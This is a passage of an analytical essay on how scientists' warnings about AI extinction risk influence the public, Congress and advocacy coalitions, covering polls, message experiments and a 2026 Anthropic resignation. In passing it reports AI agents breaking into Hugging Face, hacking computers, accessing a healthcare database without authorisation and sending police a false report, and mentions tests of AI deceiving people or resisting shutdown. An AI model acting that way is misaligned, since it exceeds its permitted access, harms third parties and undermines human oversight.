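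In its FAQs on the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute cites Asilomar as a precedent. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Berg's committee asked biologists to hold back from experiments they themselves wanted to do, whereas most people who signed the pause letter were asking somebody else to stop. The biologists were also a small profession regulating itself, while the missile treaty needed governments, as a prohibition on superintelligence would. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) draws the same contrast between Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, and the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that came into force a month later.

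### Where AI differs

| Condition | Missile treaty | Asilomar | Existential risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, prominent issue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to decision-makers | Official advisers in Washington, senior academicians in Moscow | National Academy of Sciences and health officials | Good in several countries |
| Policy field coherence | Both sides could compare warheads with interceptors | Participants could rank experiments by estimated risk | No agreed measure of the danger |
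| Early or technical stage | Before either side had a nationwide defence | Within a few years of the first experiments | Before superintelligence, but after AI became a huge industry |
| Credible and united experts | Factions agreed on limiting defences | Participants agreed on safety rules | Leading scientists contradict one another |

The commercial stakes are the most obvious difference. Quartz, drawing on Berg, notes that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies. This is broadly right but understates the biologists' commercial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the voluntary pause, and Berg knew of the plans. One of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. During the subsequent race to clone the insulin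 gene, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules.

Commercial pressure weakened the biologists' restraint within a few years, even though the industry barely existed when they met. AI companies already have products, investors and rivals. Cross expects experts to find it harder to persuade people when a policy change is expensive, and few changes would cost as much as stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

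Disagreement among experts also matters, though experts can be partly united. Adler found that the American arms control community was made up of several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. Some scientists who favoured disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure, and this agreement on the next step allowed the factions to differ about the eventual goal. On AI, Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether the danger is serious at all, so a government that prefers not to act can easily find an eminent scientist who supports its choice.

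This disagreement is hard to resolve because there is no agreed measurement. Measurements helped in a dispute over nuclear testing in the 1980s, when American officials claimed that nobody could verify a halt to Soviet tests. In July 1986 von Hippel showed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a recording from instruments in Norway. A small explosion at a Soviet test site was clearly visible on it, even though an earthquake was happening at the same time. That month an American team began installing seismometers near the test site. The Reagan administration still refused to stop testing, but its technical objection had become much weaker.

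Nobody has an instrument like this for loss of human control over AI. Belfield noted that the campaign to ban autonomous weapons would be hampered by a lack of data on their harm until armies used them. Waiting for such data on extinction would defeat the purpose of trying to prevent it. Tests of whether an AI system deceives people or resists shutdown provide some evidence, but experts disagree about how far the results apply to much more capable systems.

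AI researchers therefore meet the conditions about prominence and access better than those about measurement and unity. This fits their results so far. Governments ask them for advice and have set up institutes and panels, but none has prohibited superintelligence.

### From famous people to official panels

An individual's authority disappears when they retire or fall out of favour. Haas argues that experts gain more lasting influence by winning a place in national administrations and international secretariats. This happened after Asilomar. The US National Institutes of Health set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) examines how the meeting's legacy helped shape the European Molecular Biology Organization's role as a policy adviser.

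Three bodies now do something similar for AI.

| Body | Who chooses the members | How it records disagreement | What it may recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, and governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel | The writers describe competing views in the text | No specific policies |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The secretary-general proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | Its founding resolution sets no procedure for dissent | No specific policies |
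| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The organisers invite them | Participants can decline to sign | Whatever the signatories agree on |

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed to commission a shared review of the evidence. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD have nominated people to advise on it, but the writers decide what it contains. The January 2025 edition describes a range of opinion on loss of control, from people who find it implausible to people who expect it. Bengio is very worried, but a reader can't work out his position from that passage, which is to the report's credit.

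The UN panel has a broader mandate, which covers AI's opportunities and effects as well as its risks. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members the following February, over American objections. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. They serve in a personal capacity, and their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Such a panel is hard to dismiss as a group of friends, but its members owe their positions to a vote by governments.

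The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest of the three to Pugwash. They have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023, with Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the conveners. Participants in Beijing in March 2024 said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Hinton joined the meeting in Shanghai in July 2025.

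Millionshchikov's change of mind suggests that the private conversations at these meetings may matter more than the signed statements, and that the results could stay invisible for years. Pugwash had a chance of influencing Moscow because some of its Soviet members could reach the leadership. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Chinese participants have the same access, or whether they use it.

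The two official bodies have the better claim to represent a range of experts, but they can't recommend policies to governments. The scientists at the Dialogues can make such recommendations, but they speak only for themselves. Bengio is involved in both the Report and the Dialogues, so any agreement between the two is not entirely independent.

### Who speaks for "the experts"?

People who want a ban, people who want governments to prepare ways of slowing AI down, and people who work at AI companies need one another. Campaigners for a ban need insiders who can say what the companies are building. Insiders are safer from their employers when respected scientists and politicians support them. But each group also makes the others' work harder. An insider who asks only for preparation gives politicians a reason to ignore the demand for a ban, and that demand makes it easier for a company to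 portray its worried employees as extremists.

Employees have power that outside scientists lack. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. By June, Google had said it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes successes like this partly to the scarcity of skilled AI workers, which makes them expensive to lose. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

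Employees' power has limits. Many have signed agreements that restrict what they can say, even after they leave. Their bargaining position will also weaken if AI takes over much of the research, which Pacing the Frontier says may happen soon. An employee who wants to keep their job can support a ban only by asking the government to shut down their employer's main project.

The arms control factions coped with similar tensions by agreeing on a limited measure. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably Pacing the Frontier, which asks for tools to slow development. Company employees signed it, and Soares, who wants far more, welcomed it despite his criticisms. But while the missile treaty gave the disarmers who supported it a binding limit, Pacing the Frontier leaves open whether anyone should ever use the tools.

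The groups disagree, but the people who run the campaigns often speak for all of them. When the Statement on Superintelligence came out, Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, said that the AI companies' path was "wildly out of step" with what the public wants, what scientists think is safe and what religious leaders feel is right. He was claiming to speak for three groups, with much better evidence for some than for others. The institute had a poll to support its claim about the public. It also had signatures from some famous scientists and clergy, but surveys show that AI researchers are divided over the size of the danger and the pace of development.

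Journalists and officials tend to accept summaries such as "the experts want a ban" because they are short and come with names attached. A more accurate summary would say which experts hold a view and how they were chosen. Hinton and Bengio want a prohibition, and the International AI Safety Report describes experts who disagree about how likely loss of control is. Neither fact shows that "the experts" want a ban, and LeCun's confidence doesn't show that "the experts" think AI is safe.

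## Does expert endorsement move the public and policymakers?

AI risk campaigners publish the names of worried scientists because they expect the names to change minds. Climate campaigners hope consensus messages will do the same, and researchers have tested these messages in more than 20 experiments. They have tested warnings about AI far less, so the climate results are the best available comparison.

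### Consensus messages on climate change

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, published in 2024, describes an experiment on 10,527 people. Each participant read one of three messages, chosen at random. The first said that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The second added that 88% of climate experts think it is a crisis. The third was a control message.

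The researchers measured the effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.47 means the average person who read the message gave a higher answer than 68% of the control group.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message (*d*) | Share of the control group below the average reader of the message |
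|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People who saw the message learned what scientists think, but their own views hardly changed. The effect on their support for public action was too small to distinguish from zero.

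Adding the 88% figure made no further difference to belief, worry or support. The researchers suggest that participants had little to learn from it, since they had already guessed 84% on average, and that 88% may be too low to persuade, because even a little perceived dissent can weaken a consensus message. Both would be problems for AI campaigners. An honest message based on the 2023 AI Impacts survey would say that 58% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and readers could infer that 42% did not.

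More encouragingly for campaigners, the message about the scientific consensus on climate change didn't backfire among people on the political right or people who distrust climate scientists. These groups corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others did, mainly because their initial estimates were less accurate.

Participants read a single message once, and about two thirds had university degrees. Dan Kahan, who studies how people respond to science, questions whether such effects last outside the laboratory, where people hear competing messages and often treat an opinion as a sign of which group they belong to.

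### The gateway belief model

The main theory of how consensus messages work is the gateway belief model. According to the model, a message raises people's estimate of how many experts agree. The higher estimate strengthens their own belief and worry, which then increase their support for action.

Each link passes on only part of the effect of the one before. Suppose a message raises perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived consensus raises belief by 0.2, and each standard deviation of belief raises support by 0.3. The last two numbers are invented. The effect on support is then:

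0.47 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03

A large change at the first step can therefore leave the last almost unchanged. The later links are also harder to establish, because researchers can't randomly assign beliefs as they can messages, so they usually infer those links from correlations. The 27-country experiment didn't test the model, because the researchers hadn't measured all of the participants' beliefs beforehand.

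*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the model to AI in two experiments. Consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. Beliefs had a stronger effect when scientists seemed less able to work together effectively, and hope had a stronger effect when they seemed more able to.

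Neither experiment tested a warning of extinction. The messages made people think better of AI, and a warning would have to persuade them by some means other than hope. The results suggest only that a consensus message can affect opinions about AI.

### A poll in which expert opinion lowered concern

In 2024, AI Impacts tested arguments for existential risk in a small, informal poll of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI is to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. One argument was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

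Of the 500 people in the main round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The argument from expert opinion was the worst of all eleven at raising them, worse even than the one about music.

The likely cause is a number. The text implied that experts put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Suppose a reader gives the experts' figure a quarter of the weight and keeps three quarters for their own. Someone who started at 24% then ends up at:

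0.75 × 24% + 0.25 × 5% ≈ 19%

Someone who started at 1% would raise their estimate to 2%. If this explanation is right, participants lowered their estimates because they took the experts seriously. In that case, the poll isn't evidence that the public ignores experts, but it suggests that campaigners could reduce concern by accurately reporting what a typical AI researcher thinks.

The poll had only about 45 readers per argument in its main round, too few to support firm conclusions. The argument about music ranked third for how "compelling" people found it, which suggests that this rating means very little. People also changed their estimates more often when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

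A sound experiment would keep the rest of the text the same and vary, separately:

- who gives the warning (an AI scientist, a company head, a celebrity or nobody in particular);
- whether they state a probability, and how high it is;
- whether they give a reason;
- whether an equally eminent expert disagrees.

Such a study would also record people's starting estimates, include a group that reads no warning, and question everyone again weeks later. It would have to be large, because a simple comparison of two groups needs nearly 1,600 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.10. With 45 in each, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 or more, which is bigger than any effect in the climate experiment.

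### Which messages do people prefer?

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Messages about concrete harms also beat appeals to consensus.

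This method measures which messages people prefer, not whether the messages persuade them. One theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people, and nobody checked whether participants signed anything. Each theme was also judged on only three messages, so a single unpopular one about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

The foundation had an interest in the result, which supports the kind of campaign it favours. The paper argues for campaigning on everyday harms before it presents the test. But its authors say that warnings of extinction had moved them to act, so they weren't trying to show that the danger is unreal.

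Some AI ethics researchers fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that people worried more about bias and misinformation than about extinction, and that hearing about extinction didn't make them worry less about those problems.

The most direct evidence on endorsements comes from focus groups that the research company Engagious ran in July and August 2026, in which participants reacted to a script as they listened to it. The first-round script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

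For the second round, the company replaced the three names with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the danger no longer seemed like conjecture.

The company had also changed other parts of the script, dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and admitting that the risk sounds like science fiction. It used no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes. The three men also run AI companies, and conservatives who distrust them might have reacted differently to Hinton. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds for the wider public, campaigners may not need to convince people about extinction to win support for regulation.

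### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, three weeks after the last focus group, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Hardly anybody had heard of him, but his warning reached a huge audience. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that senior people express fear in private but choose their words in the press "to sound sensible".

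Several better-known people had resigned with warnings before him. Lichtenberg gives most of the figures below. The later count for Mrinank Sharma comes from The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, and the later count for Coxon comes from Fortune (2026).

| Person | Company | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
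| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours, later more than 7 million |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 150 million within two days |

The table counts views, and one person can account for several, but the difference between Coxon and the other two is still very large. Hinton's 2023 warning can't be included because it spread mainly through the press.

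Coxon's main claim was about what AI developers believe, so his colleagues could check it. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years. A third, Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate". The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

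The replies support what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs. But they are far from independent evidence of the danger itself, because all three researchers work on safety at the same company.

Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei and others in 2016, before Anthropic existed, also supported the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

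### Why did this warning spread?

One explanation is that people trusted Coxon as an insider with nothing to gain. There is good reason to think he was sincere, because he left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he pointed out that he no longer benefited from raising the company's value.

But Leike and Sharma were also insiders, and more senior than Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months. The insiders who signed Pacing the Frontier in July hadn't drawn as much attention either. Insider status may have been necessary, but it can't explain why Coxon drew more attention than the others. Coxon's plainer language may explain some of the difference. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and Sharma wrote of a world in peril from several crises, while Coxon said that AI could kill everyone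 by 2030. Replies from people still at Anthropic may also have prolonged the attention.

Another explanation is that the audience had already turned against the industry. Lichtenberg points out that data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in one poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. Opponents of data centres had also begun to cite AI experts.

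This fits the timing quite well, and it would explain why people were ready to hear that AI companies behave recklessly, but not why they would believe that AI could cause human extinction. Someone can object to a data centre's noise and still think that Coxon is talking nonsense. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives some evidence that the two attitudes are separate. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%. Among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%, although the Republican governor of Texas was among those who moved to restrict data centres.

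The last explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible when examples of it come easily to mind. When someone expresses the claim publicly, others find it more plausible and repeat it, so more people hear it. The process can start from something as accidental as which accounts share a post first, and it can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one.

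A cascade could explain how a small difference in content produced a gap of more than 20 to 1 in views, but that explanation fits almost any viral post. Researchers could test it by showing people the same warning with different view counts, or by varying how often they see it, and measuring how plausible they find it.

The three explanations are compatible. Data centres and the Hugging Face incident had probably made people more receptive, Coxon's bluntness and his colleagues' replies gave them something to share, and repetition accounted for much of the remaining attention. The relative size of these effects is unknown. The number of views isn't evidence for or against Coxon's claims, since every view is of the same testimony.

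### From attention to belief and priority

An endorsement can win attention without changing anyone's beliefs, and people can believe in a danger without treating it as a priority. Coxon's post won attention, which was unusual. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, online searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low through the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. In a poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026).

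It is much less clear that the post changed beliefs. The share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll alone had a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be due to chance. The question was also about AI's impact today, not extinction.

Other polls look dramatic but can't show a change:

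- In June, 27% of registered voters told pollsters that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
- In mid-September, 63% of Americans feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).
- Later that month, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

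People can fear something, or be concerned about it, without thinking it likely, so these figures do not show a rise from 27% to 73% in four months.

The causal evidence about belief comes from experiments, most of it not about endorsements of AI risk. The climate experiment shows that a consensus message can change beliefs slightly. In the AI Impacts poll, expert opinion seems to have moved estimates in the wrong direction for campaigners. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed became more worried, but they had heard an hour of argument, not just an endorsement.

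The priority voters give AI is even harder to change. In the June poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't name it, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI. So only about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly more than the 6% among all voters.

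Perhaps many of them had said "likely" without much thought, or saw nothing that they or the government could do. An AI reporter at Fortune complained that Coxon's post, like others before it, left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". The June poll came before the post, so it can't show whether the post made AI a higher priority. None of the message tests measured this either. They asked people to choose between messages about AI, which doesn't show how much AI matters to them compared with the cost of living.

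People do express policy preferences when polled. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This position is closer to what the signatories of Pacing the Frontier asked for than to a ban on superintelligence.

### What happened in Congress

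Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and the Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, also quotes a senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The Democrat still supported a special committee on AI, because its members would save other committees the work of learning about the subject.

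Many of the proposals predated the warning. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, already had a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to make companies build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on an existing bill to set up a federal programme for testing advanced AI. Their letter cited the recent hacking by AI agents, which they said had "removed lingering doubts" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In that letter, as in the second round of focus groups, an incident had the influence that campaigners often expect famous names to have.

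Bernie Sanders went furthest, unveiling a bill with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). A week later Kokotajlo, who had also resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely, testified to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. He estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI companies would fully automate their own research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

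Insiders' warnings therefore seem to have helped put AI on the agenda and get worried experts a hearing. The timing makes this plausible, but the Hugging Face incident, anger about data centres and the approaching election also drew attention to AI, so nobody can say how much of the activity was due to Coxon. The most eager legislators had mostly wanted regulation already, which fits Haas's suggestion that leaders may listen to experts mainly when the advice serves their existing goals.

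There is even less evidence that endorsements produce laws. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 although Hinton and Bengio had supported it. In mid-September 2026, the leaders in Washington who could pass or block a law were unmoved. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned against smothering American innovation. Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres before the House's six-week recess, but no vote on a broader AI bill.

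## How do other groups borrow the standing of AI risk experts?

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders drafted a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres across the United States. Its findings cite Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Its conditions for resuming construction include union jobs at the new data centres, but Hinton's standing on AI risk doesn't extend to labour issues.

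Sanders was borrowing, which means using another group's recognised authority to support one's own demand. There are four main ways to do it:

- joint signature, where the group and the experts sign the same text;
- citation, where the group quotes experts, who may never have heard of the demand;
- adoption of vocabulary, where the group uses the experts' terms without relying on any particular expert;
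- recruitment, where the group gets the expert to come and speak.

Anyone who campaigns on a technical subject has to rely on experts, so borrowing their standing isn't a fault in itself, but the cited expertise should be relevant to the demand. One way to check is to imagine that the expert withdrew the claim, and see whether the case for the demand would be weaker. If Hinton announced that AI could not cause extinction, the case for government checks on new AI models would be weaker, but the case for union jobs would be as strong as before. Passing or failing this test doesn't determine whether a demand is wise, since there may be other reasons for or against it.

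### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is the broadest example of joint signature. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Coalition members therefore probably had more say over the text than people who signed the pause letter had over that one.

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists signatory organisations including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, alongside groups that campaign on AI risk, such as ControlAI and Pause AI. Bengio and Russell endorsed it too, as did Bannon, Beck and Rice from the 2025 superintelligence coalition.

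The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 33 principles under five themes. The last column of the table compares them with the four-step argument for existential risk.

| Theme | Principles | Examples | Does the risk argument support them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence for now, off-switches, no AI that copies itself | Yes |
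| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No monopolies, no bailouts, no irreversible loss of human agency | Only the last example |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No emotional exploitation of children, labels on AI-made content | No |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | Privacy, free speech, no legal personhood for AI | Hardly, though an AI with legal rights might be harder to switch off |
| Responsibility of AI companies | 7 | Independent safety standards, liability, fiduciary duties for AI that gives medical or financial advice | About half |

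On a generous count, the argument supports about a dozen of the 33. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the text. The principle on superintelligence is nearly the same as the 2025 statement, but its condition is easier to meet. The 2025 statement required scientific consensus that development "will be done safely", whereas the declaration requires consensus that it "can be".

Signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so their signatures are not evidence that the teachers' union wants superintelligence banned or that Bengio has a view on how chatbots affect childhood. Readers can still learn something by matching each principle to the signatories who know its subject, such as the union on children and Bengio on AI. Campaigners misuse the list when they cite all of it as expert support for every principle.

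Each side had a popular demand that the other could use. In polling that Hardin reports, the most popular principle was the AI risk groups' central demand that humanity remain in control of AI, with 83% agreeing. The second, at 77%, was the family and child-safety groups' principle that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI.

### Company leaders' words in court

Some of these groups went on working together. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco. Three of them had signed the declaration: the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which supplied one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, had also signed it. The joint lawsuit, filed eight months after the declaration, is much better evidence of an advocacy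 coalition than a shared signature.

The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

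- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or enjoyment of the public.

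Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the defendants' own words for much of its opening. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's phrase "summoning the demon". The plaintiffs comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

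The quotations vary in strength. The plaintiffs say the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of everyone on Earth. But in the opening paragraphs only Amodei's quotation contains a number, and "really, really badly" could mean something short of extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said only that it was important to make sure superintelligence "serves rather than endangers us". Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so this is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than it looks.

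Even so, the suit does better on the test than Sanders's bill. Company heads know what their firms are building, and they warned about the activity the plaintiffs want to stop. If they all withdrew their warnings, the plaintiffs would have a weaker case.

The warnings can't settle the legal questions, though, because an estimate of danger doesn't show that development is an unfair business practice or that a judge should stop it. Past incidents may matter more here because somebody has already suffered from them. The complaint describes the Hugging Face breach, unauthorised access to an Australian healthcare database and a false report that an AI model sent to Philadelphia's police. The plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. No court had ruled on any of this by 13 November.

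The suit gives company leaders a reason to say less. An executive who gives an honest P(doom) in an interview may see it quoted in a legal complaint. Coxon had already accused senior people of choosing their words carefully in the press. Supporting a slowdown also carries legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

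Public Citizen has little sympathy for the people it quotes in court. In a statement from the group, its AI policy director, J.B. Branch, accused technology companies of fighting "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then asking for help with dangers they had helped create. Quoting them is consistent with this criticism, because people can be right about a danger they are responsible for.

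### Data centres and extinction

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also relies on citation. It begins with two lists of findings. The first has ten items about the consequences of AI, six of them about jobs, and only Hinton's explicitly mentions extinction. The bill also gives the net worth of five billionaires on the list, which is irrelevant to whether their predictions are right but fits Sanders's argument that a few rich men are making decisions for everyone.

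The second list contains calls for regulation or a pause, including the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. These are closer to what the bill would do, but still quite different. The pause letter was about training new systems, whereas the bill would stop companies from building or upgrading data centres and still let them train any system in the ones they already had. The bill would eventually slow the most ambitious projects, because larger systems need more computing power.

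The drafters also cite Hassabis and Amodei, who had said they would support a slowdown if other countries joined. But Sanders's moratorium would start in the United States without waiting for other countries. The bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. That would put some pressure on them to follow, but it wouldn't stop a country that makes its own chips. The Democratic senator Mark Warner said that a moratorium "would be idiocy" because China would move faster, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

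Most of the conditions for lifting the moratorium are unrelated to loss of control. One is federal review of AI products before release, partly to protect "the future of humanity", and Hinton's warning supports that condition. The others require Congress to share AI's profits with the public, protect consumers from higher electricity bills, avoid harm to the climate and give local communities a veto. The moratorium would stay in force until these were met, even if AI became perfectly safe.

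The scientists' warnings more directly support Sanders's later proposal, a ban on superintelligence. He floated it on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, saying that humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill that followed would also pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules, according to TheWrap. The case for that bill would be much weaker if Hinton and Bengio withdrew their warnings.

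### What politicians mean by "existential"

Sanders spoke of "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race" when he announced the data centre bill, according to NOTUS. His co-sponsor, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, used "existential" for harms that fall short of human extinction. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she complained about surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, and then warned of "the existential harm AI poses to our society".

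Borrowed vocabulary is harder to check than a citation, because the listener has to guess which expert's claim the speaker has in mind. For example, after Coxon's resignation Ted Cruz called AI a "catastrophic risk" on the television programme *The View*, according to AInauten's *Lawmakers blast AI companies after researcher warns of human extinction by 2030*. He had previously used "catastrophic" for the consequences of losing the AI race to China, as reported in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Catastrophic risk from AI is a reason to slow down, while the risk of losing to China is a reason to speed up, so the word alone doesn't show which policy he favours.

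Cruz has also used Musk as an authority. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* recounts that Cruz once asked Musk about the chance of killer robots annihilating humanity, and that Musk said 10 to 20%. Musk added that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

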